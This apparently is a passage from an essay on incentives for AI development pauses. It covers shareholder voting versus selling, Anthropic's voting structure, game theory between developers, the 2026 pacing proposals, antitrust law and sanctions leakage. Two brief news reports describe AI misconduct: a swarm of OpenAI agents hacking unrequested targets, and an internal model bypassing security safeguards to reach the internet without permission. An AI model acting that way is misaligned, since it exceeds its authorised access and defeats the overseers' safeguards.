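An AI developer will still have owners even if it one day replaces its researchers with software. Shareholders who dislike the developer's conduct can sell their shares or vote to change that conduct. In theory, voting suits people with little at stake much better than selling does, but few AI developers give outside shareholders enough votes to decide the outcome.

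*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses a single model to compare exit (selling a company's shares or boycotting its products) with voice (voting on what the company does). In the model, a company can avoid causing harm worth h by giving up d in profit. Each investor counts other people's gains and losses at a fraction λ of her own, so a purely selfish investor has a λ of zero. The paper's example is pollution, but a pause has the same structure if it costs a developer profit and makes a disaster less likely.

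### Why a small shareholder votes for a pause

Suppose a pause would cost a developer's shareholders $10 billion and avert harm worth $40 billion. Ruth owns one billionth of the shares, and her λ is one millionth, so she would give up $1 of her own to save other people $1 million. If her vote decides the matter, the pause costs her $10. Other people gain $40 billion and the other shareholders lose almost $10 billion. Ruth values this net gain of about $30 billion at $30,000, so she votes for the pause.

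In general, a shareholder who owns a fraction a of the company votes for the pause if

λ × [h − (1 − a) × d] > a × d

The right-hand side is her own loss, which shrinks with her holding, while the left-hand side hardly changes. For someone with a tiny holding, the condition becomes h > d for any λ above zero. If people like Ruth hold most of the votes, they will approve exactly the pauses that do more good than harm. A shareholder with 10% of the company would lose $1 billion, so he would vote for the same pause only if his λ were above about 3%.

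Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 it could have burned a toxic substance for $19 million, but instead released it into the Ohio River, causing harm that later researchers put at $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so its share of the cost of burning the waste would have been $3.8 million. An investor with $500,000 spread across today's whole stock market would have borne 19 cents. The example is hypothetical, since there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), a summary of an earlier version, adds that managers with stock options are also too reluctant to prevent harm, because they bear too much of the cost.

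Ruth is very unlikely to cast the deciding vote, but this discourages her less than it discouraged Anna, who would give up $20 whether or not her cancellation made a difference. Ruth's vote costs her $10 only if it decides the result, so a low chance of deciding it reduces her expected cost and benefit in the same proportion. Voting still takes effort, however. If her chance of deciding the result is one in 100,000, voting is worth about 30 cents to her, which may not be worth even a few minutes' effort. Small shareholders do vote, and some may just like doing so.

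Shareholders also cannot free-ride once the vote is over. If the pause passes, every share loses value, including those of people who voted against it. Broccardo and colleagues compare this to a tax.

### Why selling achieves less

If Ruth sells her shares, a buyer who cares less about the harm gets her vote. The developer neither gains nor loses money from the trade. Selling can influence the developer only if so many investors sell that the share price falls, and its managers care about the price.

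A lower price also attracts less concerned investors, which is a form of leakage. In the model, if 10% of investors refuse to own companies that do harm, each such company's value falls by only 10% of what it would cost to stop the harm. If pausing would cost each company $10 billion, its value would drop by $1 billion. Fewer than 10% of companies would change their conduct. If the investors shun just one company, they have no effect, because other people buy its shares and sell them shares in other companies in return.

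Selling also takes much more concern than voting. A seller moves only her own money, so the good she does is roughly in proportion to what she gives up, while a pivotal voter commits every shareholder's money. In the model, nobody sells unless the most concerned investors have a λ of at least three quarters of d/h. That threshold would be about 19% if every company faced the choice in Ruth's example, whereas a λ of one millionth was enough to make her vote for the pause.

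The same threshold applies to customers who boycott a product. Broccardo and colleagues expect workers to have more success than customers if skilled staff are harder to replace, as they are for AI developers.

The model assumes that investors care only about consequences, but some sell because they think owning the shares is wrong. The Quakers of Philadelphia took this view of slaveholding in 1758, when they required their members to give it up. Like some boycotters, an investor who feels this way about an AI developer has a reason to sell even if the company doesn't notice.

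Studies of share prices support the model's prediction that selling has little effect. Broccardo and colleagues cite Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan, who found in 1999 that the divestment campaign against apartheid had no impact on the share prices of South African companies. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen found in 2021 that companies' values did not detectably change when a leading index of socially responsible American companies added or dropped them. If exclusion doesn't lower a company's value, it probably doesn't much raise its cost of capital, the return it must offer investors to get their money. Another study found that prices fell slightly when a large, influential investor announced that it was selling.

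A campaign to sell shares may have political influence even if the share price doesn't change. It makes news each time a famous person or institution joins, whereas a shareholder vote makes news at most twice, when the company announces it and when it counts the votes. Broccardo and colleagues therefore think a highly motivated minority may do better by selling. In their model, voting can achieve nothing if most shareholders are purely selfish.

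Refusing to buy new shares could hurt a developer more than selling old ones, because the developer receives the money from new shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave investors a chance to refuse. If any did so on moral grounds, they were too few to dampen demand. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares, far more than it had planned, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. The price rose 17% on the first day.

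Anthropic's listing raised $107.3 billion, including a private sale to other companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so it may need investors again. But $69.8 billion of those commitments is due within a year, so it could probably keep going if investors refused to fund it for a short time.

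### What voting requires

Broccardo and colleagues assume that companies must obey the result of a vote. In the United States, most shareholder proposals are only advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes.

Somebody must also pay to put the proposal to a vote. Suppose this costs $1 million, and a fund offers to do it if investors cover the expense through their fees. In the pause example, an investor would contribute only if her λ were above $1 million divided by $30 billion, or one in 30,000. Ruth's λ is lower than that, so she would not contribute, even though she would vote for the pause.

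Most people who own shares hold them through funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. If managers interpret their legal duty as serving clients' financial interests, they may vote against a pause that most of their clients want. But BlackRock, a large asset manager, has started to let some clients decide how to vote, and the investment firm Engine No. 1 set up a fund with the ticker symbol VOTE that advertises how it will use its votes. An investor who moves her money to such a fund gives it more votes, so she has more influence than she would by selling one company's shares and buying another's.

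Shareholders must also agree on the size of the harm, which is difficult with pollution and much harder with an AI disaster that hasn't happened. If most of them think a pause that costs $10 billion would avert only $5 billion of harm, they will reject it even if it would actually avert $40 billion. A shareholder who thinks about the harm but ignores the other owners' losses would make the opposite mistake, voting for the pause even if it averted only $5 billion of harm. Managers know more about the danger than shareholders do, but they have their own pay to protect.

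The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 12% in 2020 and 20% in the first half of 2021. Broccardo and colleagues also cite a study by Lakshmi Naaraayanan and others, who found that companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental investors targeted them with proposals. This suggests even advisory votes can have an effect. But a developer's carelessness is harder to measure than a factory's emissions, and many of the reductions may have cost far less than a pause would.

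### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

At the listing price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so Ruth could buy a billionth of the company for about $1,100. Her shares would come with votes, but all the public investors together could not outvote the founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
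|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One vote per share, and together 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven |
| N | Strategic business partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it |
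| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a limited set of matters |

General matters include most shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust doesn't choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The company cannot dilute the founders' control by issuing more shares, because the voting weight of the single Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%. If 80% of Class A votes supported a pause and Founder LLC opposed it, the proposal would get about 40% of the total and fail. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A investors cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

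Any four of the seven founders can normally decide how Founder LLC votes. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Public investors could therefore decide a proposal if, for example, three founders supported it, three opposed it and one abstained. They would also gain power if fewer than three eligible founders remained for 90 consecutive days, which would start a 450-day countdown to the end of the Class F share. The trust could still choose most of the board after the share ended.

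The founders have much more to lose from a pause than Ruth does. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows that each owned about 243 million Class A shares in September, including some stock options. Each founder's holding was nearly 2% of the company, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. A $10 billion pause would cost each founder about $180 million, so a founder would need a λ of about 0.6% to vote for it, about 6,000 times Ruth's. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. If they count those shares as already belonging to other people, a λ of about 0.12% is enough.

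In the model, the ideal voter cares a little about others and owns no shares. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust come close, because they are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. However, they choose directors and do not set the company's strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator thezvi also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

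Founder control could help a pause survive. Suppose ordinary shareholders controlled Anthropic and voted for a pause that cut its value from $1,100 billion to $1,090 billion. A bidder could offer them $1,095 billion, cancel the pause and make $5 billion. If the bidder said that anyone who held out would get a lower price later, Ruth would sell even though she would have voted against the bid, because her refusal would almost certainly not stop the takeover. Anna has the same problem. American companies have legal defences against such bids, and the founders' votes add another. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the prospectus warns investors that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger.

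### Other developers, and the problem of rivals

Outside shareholders have little formal power at several of Anthropic's competitors. A nonprofit controls OpenAI. Broccardo and colleagues cite Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, as a case in which shareholder voting cannot work. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it listed in June 2026.

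Activist shareholders still spent years raising children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports. The activists had identified a risk that became very expensive for every shareholder, but they could not make Zuckerberg act on it.

Even shareholders with a majority might reject a pause at a single developer. If its rivals took over more than three quarters of the dangerous work, the pause would avert less than $10 billion of harm, and Ruth would vote against it unless the rivals' shareholders gained enough to make up the difference. Anthropic's leaders appear to have taken a similar position, since thezvi reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will not slow down on its own.

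Someone who owns shares in every developer could in theory vote for all of them to pause together. Broccardo and colleagues show that voting on many companies at once does not change the decision of an investor like Ruth, because her losses and the benefit to others grow in the same proportion. But she would need a majority at each company, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta only the people already in control could agree to a joint pause.

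## Pauses agreed between developers

The people who control a developer may want to pause but fear doing it alone, because a rival that carries on could take their customers and their lead. A rival's promise to pause too would help only if they could rely on it. Outsiders can make such a promise more reliable by penalising any developer that breaks it.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, promise each other that they will pause. The numbers below measure what each company gets, including its own interest in avoiding a disaster.

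| | Birch pauses | Birch carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 3 each | Alder 0, Birch 5 |
| Alder carries on | Alder 5, Birch 0 | 1 each |

Alder gets more by carrying on, whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. Both therefore carry on and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that students played in front of an observer in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment.

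A company that breaks the pause gains 2 points, so outsiders can deter it with an expected penalty above 2 points. If they catch only half of all breaches, the penalty itself must be above 4. If each point is worth $1 billion, the penalty must exceed $4 billion, while the largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

| Outsider | What it can do to a company that breaks the pause | What may stop it |
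|---|---|---|
| Customers | Cancel subscriptions and contracts | They can't see a secret training run |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Refuse to provide computing power | They would lose a very large customer |
| Evaluators | Report the breach to everyone else | They need access, and independence from the company that grants it |
| Regulators | Fine the company or block its models | They need a law that gives them the power |

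Suppliers have the most leverage of any private outsider, but some of them own part of the company they would have to punish. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in a single quarter. If either supplier cut off the developer it has invested in, it would lose a customer and some of the value of its investment.

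Evaluators make other people's penalties more effective, though they can't penalize a developer themselves. If they raise the chance of catching a breach from 50% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter one falls from 4 to about 2.2.

### Why a bigger fine can backfire

Regulators could also try to make up for poor detection with enormous fines, but evaluators make mistakes, and a company that expects to be fined wrongly may refuse to join the agreement. For example, if a pause allows safety research, an evaluator might mistake a permitted experiment for a forbidden one.

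Suppose evaluators catch a cheat half the time and wrongly accuse an honest company 10% of the time. If the fine is F, an honest company expects 3 − 0.1F and a cheat expects 5 − 0.5F, so a company does better by being honest when F is above 5. Joining also has to be better than the 1 each company gets without an agreement, which requires F to be below 20, so any fine between 5 and 20 will work.

If evaluators wrongly accuse honest companies 25% of the time, the fine has to be above 8 to deter cheating and below 8 to keep honest companies in the agreement, so no fine does both. But if the evaluators also catch 90% of cheats, any fine between about 3.1 and 8 works. Better detection deters cheating without increasing what honest companies lose to false accusations, as a larger fine would.

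### What makes a rival easier to trust

Outsiders might punish a company only if it breaks the pause while its rival keeps it. Suppose this reduces the payoff from breaking the pause alone from 5 to 2.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Alder now prefers to do whatever Birch does, so it should pause only if it thinks Birch is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help companies cooperate on safety, and each corresponds to part of this game.

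| Factor | What it means in the game | A half-point improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | How likely Alder thinks Birch is to pause | Does not apply |
| Shared upside | What each gets if both pause | 3 becomes 3.5 |
| Low exposure | What a company gets if it pauses alone | 0 becomes 0.5 |
| Low advantage | What a company gets if it breaks the pause alone | 2.5 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | What each gets if both carry on | 1 becomes 0.5 |

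Any one of the half-point changes reduces the confidence Alder needs from two thirds to one half. An AI accident that frightened both companies could therefore make a pause easier to agree on by lowering what each expects from carrying on.

The advantage of breaking a pause may also be smaller than developers assume. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company to enter a market doesn't always win, since later ones can learn from its research and avoid its mistakes. AI development may have no end point, in which case a company that cheats gains only a temporary lead. They recommend correcting such mistaken beliefs, along with joint research, more outside oversight and stronger incentives to meet safety standards. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. If Alder assumes this about Birch, it will not trust Birch enough to pause.

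### A pause that starts with a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a procedure for deciding when developers should pause together. It begins with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer systems without human help. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development. Other developers pause related work when they are told about the result. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

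Giving notice is the riskiest step for the company that made the discovery. Its rivals learn that it has stopped and that the capability is achievable, which may tempt them to hurry. A developer that expects this has a reason to test its models less thoroughly, because it has to pause only if it finds a danger.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes developers comply.

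| Version | How a pause comes about | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself after a failed test | The public, by criticising developers that carry on |
| Agreement | Developers agree in advance when all of them will pause | The developers that signed |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every member's models, and all pause if any model fails | The auditor, who can see which members comply |
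| Law | The law requires developers to run tests and to pause after a failure | A regulator |

The voluntary version needs no negotiation, but the public may never hear about the failed test. Under an agreement, competitors are the members most likely to notice a breach, and they would be glad to embarrass one another. A shared auditor is more credible and can apply the same test to everyone, but someone else must still impose any large penalty. Only a regulator can compel developers that never agreed to take part. Alaga and Schuett thought coordinated pausing was promising but expected competition law to be a serious obstacle.

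### From calls for a slowdown to a promise

The idea of developers limiting their own speed is older than the recent campaigns. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

Anthropic revived the idea in June 2026 with a report on AI systems that help build their successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. The San Francisco march for a conditional pause and the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July.

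On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive responded with his own plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

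Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading developer would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which did not depend on what rivals did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

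Leaders of three rival developers replied within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. The protesters had asked companies to commit to pausing if another did, but none of the three leaders made that commitment in his reply.

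David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that the companies were only trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

### Two pauses by single companies

Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, though in response to a failure of its own. An internal model had bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission, according to Business Standard. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September.

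Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the company's measures voluntary and unilateral. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

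Anthropic has used some of the delay for safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

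Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days when a model is much more powerful than its predecessors. He also proposed letting regulators block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards.

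OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. The statement proposes limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence and a series of capability thresholds that developers may cross only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea".

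OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's prediction of the next piece of text is about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI has started to publish its scores, which may help rivals judge how fast it is progressing. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports. Until they agree on one method, two companies could disagree about whether either had reached a threshold.

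| 2026 | What it was | Did it depend on rivals? | Could outsiders check it? | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July: protesters' request | Proposal | Yes | The promise, but not the pause without inspectors | Public criticism |
| 12 September: Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators | Commitment | No | Yes, by asking the evaluators | Public criticism |
| 12 September: joint limits on progress | Proposal | Yes | Yes, if every developer admitted evaluators | None agreed |
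| September: OpenAI's pause | Action | No | OpenAI's statement describes no outside check | None |
| 30 November: Anthropic's delay | Action | No | Partly, through evaluators | None |
| 30 November: OpenAI's thresholds | Proposal | Yes, through shared standards | Not until developers agree on measures | None named |

The companies' actions in 2026 were all unilateral, and the plans that depended on rivals remained proposals. A unilateral pause is easier to start because it needs no negotiation, but the company may lose ground to rivals that keep working. OpenAI said its pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

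Anthropic's delay also gives OpenAI little reason to delay. Anthropic did not offer to wait longer if OpenAI waited too, or threaten to resume early if it didn't. Amodei relies instead on what he calls a race to the top, in which customers and recruits favour the more careful company until its rivals copy it. He says that other companies became much more interested in a practice after a few candidates turned them down because they lacked it. Companies may well copy an inexpensive practice for this reason, but recruits would have to care a great deal about safety to make delaying an important model worthwhile.

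Investors did not punish Anthropic for waiting. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. If delays harm developers less than they fear, the game's payoff of 0 for pausing alone is too low, and cooperation is easier than it appears.

### Reasons to doubt the promises

Competition with China limits how long American developers are willing to pause. Amodei wrote in September that if they slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security. He puts the lead at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of it. The same delay is more dangerous to Anthropic's position among American companies, because the leading ones are rarely more than a few months apart.

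In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The governments he hoped to involve in his September plan did not welcome it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

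Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. He asks why the industry should police itself. Fudan University had made a similar point about the timing of Anthropic's June report, which appeared days after the company reportedly filed for its stock-market listing.

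A leader can gain from a pause that keeps every developer in its current position. Suppose Alder is ahead, and a joint pause is worth 5 to Alder and 1 to Birch instead of 3 to each. The total is unchanged, but Birch gets no more than it would by racing, so it has no reason to agree. A leader that sincerely wants a pause may therefore have to make a concession, such as pausing for longer than its rivals or sharing its safety research.

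The independence of the evaluators is also in dispute. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to report its client. The problem would be reduced if all the developers paid into a fund for evaluations and somebody else chose the evaluators.

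Anthropic's progress since September is another reason for doubt. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, it also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped to find a new algorithm relevant to encryption. METR's estimate came before the delay, so it can't show whether the delay will work. But Amodei had said in September that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Under that definition, a developer can keep releasing new models without breaking its promise, so outsiders who wanted to punish a breach would struggle to identify one.

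### When a joint pause is illegal

A joint pause may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without examining their effects. These include agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

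A promise by several developers to slow down together could look like a restriction of output. Holland & Knight contrast it with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which courts would probably view more favorably. For the same reason, John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies chose their words badly. He told Clubic in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that they could have emphasized shared safety procedures and presented slower releases only as a consequence.

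An agreement may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is good. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused cases until the government raised their fees. They argued that low pay was harming their clients. The Supreme Court accepted that higher fees might improve the defence of the poor, but still held the boycott illegal per se.

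Developers that paused together would not be demanding a higher price, but they could gain commercially by saving money and protecting their positions. They would therefore look more like the lawyers than like the Claiborne County customers. An earlier case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), is also discouraging. Engineers had forbidden one another to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court ruled that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

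Specialists disagree about how far these precedents reach. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. He would defend it under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions on competition that a legitimate joint project needs. A shared testing programme that required members to hold back a model until it passed might qualify, but a promise to train nothing new for six months, with no joint project attached, would be much harder to defend.

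Even a conditional promise made in public carries some legal risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal how its only rival could end a price war. The commission could object whether or not the rival accepted. Saying "we will pause if they do" is not price fixing, but a lawyer might still advise a chief executive against it.

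Competitors also risk breaking the law if they enforce a pause themselves. In the 1930s American dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and ran a private system of inspectors and fines. The Supreme Court held this illegal in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), even if the copying was itself unlawful. Developers and chip suppliers who agreed to cut off a company that refused to pause would run a similar risk, though a supplier acting on its own can normally stop selling to that company.

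European Union law has similar prohibitions but a clearer way to justify an agreement. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, technical development or investment. It exempts agreements that bring improvements whose benefits consumers share, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place.

Two cases show how much the content of the agreement matters. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner engines, they agreed not to do better than the law required. In 1999, the Commission approved an agreement between washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models, because the savings and the environmental benefits outweighed the higher prices. A pause to make models safer resembles the second agreement more than the first.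 But the developers would have to show that the pause reduced the danger and that no milder measure would be enough, which is much harder than measuring how much electricity a washing machine uses.

### Proposals for an exemption

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to let developers discuss certain safety matters. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies resisted because they feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

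Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objected to a few companies writing the rules under such an exemption. OpenAI doubted that an exemption was needed. Its chief lobbyist said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

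OpenAI's view is reasonable for conversations about safety, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws this distinction. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could rely on similar reasoning to warn one another about a dangerous capability, as Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires. The 2014 statement does not cover agreements about release dates or the pace of research, so the joint pause that follows the warning would be much harder to defend under antitrust law.

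Regulators could clarify the rules without creating an exemption. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in 2026. According to AI Central, one research group proposed a safe harbour for joint research by companies with no more than 25% of the market. The leading AI developers together might well exceed that share. The companies could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern.

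A favourable answer from the department would not fully protect the developers. State governments and private companies could still sue, and a court would not have to follow the department's opinion. A customer who claimed that a joint pause had raised prices could seek three times its losses. Only Congress can create a full exemption. Congress could also make an exemption unnecessary by requiring every developer to pause at the same threshold, since each company would then be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with its rivals.

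## Governments with little at stake

If Congress made every American developer pause, developers in other countries could carry on, and some American ones might try to move abroad. A lasting pause therefore needs many governments to take part. Most of them have no leading AI developer to restrain, and each would get only a small share of the benefit, so they have much the same reason to free ride as a chatbot's customers do.

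### Why sanctions leak

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips a year, 10,000 from each of ten countries. Nine governments object to its conduct and stop the sales. Factories in the tenth country raise their output and sell the developer 55,000 chips. The developer loses 45,000 chips instead of 90,000, so leakage is one half. The tenth country can also charge more than before, because the developer has no other supplier. It therefore profits most when all the other countries keep to the sanction, as did merchants who broke medieval embargoes.

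In his 2015 book *Busted Sanctions*, Bryan Early studied countries that help the targets of sanctions. Many trade with the target for profit, and some are allies of the government that imposed the sanctions. Dubai's merchants supplied Iran for years while the United Arab Emirates relied on American protection. Other governments help the target for political reasons, as the Soviet Union helped Cuba. Early found that sanctions were much less likely to succeed when a target had this kind of support.

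Governments that want sanctions can pay less concerned governments to join, penalise them for dealing with the target, or work through an institution that those governments don't want to damage. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) found that governments cooperated more when an international institution had called for the sanctions, and when the leading government was bearing a heavy cost. A leader that bears such a cost is less likely to drop the sanctions and leave its partners exposed.

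Two of Martin's cases date from 1982. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, Britain persuaded the rest of the European Community to ban Argentine imports. Most members had no interest in the islands, but they had other business to settle with Britain, including the Community's budget. Even so, Italy and Ireland dropped out after about a month. In the other case, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline while its own farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. European governments refused. A government that asked others to give up chip sales while its own developers kept training models would probably be refused too.

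### How often sanctions work

The best-known evidence on sanctions between states is a collection of cases that researchers in Washington began in the 1980s. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues cover 174 cases from 1914 to 2000 and again find that sanctions succeed about a third of the time. According to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), optimists and pessimists both cite the project's success rate because they disagree about whether a third is impressive.

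In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the 1990 edition and accepted only five of them.

| Pape's verdict | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Military force or a coup settled the dispute | 18 |
| The target did not make the concession demanded | 8 |
| The dispute was commercial, so it was not a political sanction | 6 |
| The evidence does not show what decided the outcome | 3 |
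| Sanctions worked | 5 |

Pape also removed 30 cases he thought did not belong in the collection, leaving five successes in 85, or 6%. He considered three of the five trivial, including Canada's agreement not to move its embassy in Israel. The success most relevant to AI involved a dangerous technology. In the 1970s, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel after pressure from the United States and Canada, though Pape found the reasons for its decision unclear.

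Pape found little sign that sanctions work better when they do more damage, as they should if leakage were the main reason they fail. In the eight cases that cost the target at least 4.6% of its national income, he counted one clear success and another that military force could also explain. Iraq lost 48% of its income for more than five years without giving in. He blames the resilience of modern states, whose citizens rally against foreign pressure and whose rulers can shift the hardship onto people with no power. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed his analysis, and he answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

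A company should be easier to coerce than a state because it has no citizens to rally or to bear the hardship in its place. Pape also accepts that economic pressure can be useful in purely economic disputes. But a government may decide that its leading developer is a national asset. Sanctions on the developer would then become a dispute with that government, and Pape's pessimism about sanctions against states would apply.

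### The Montreal Protocol

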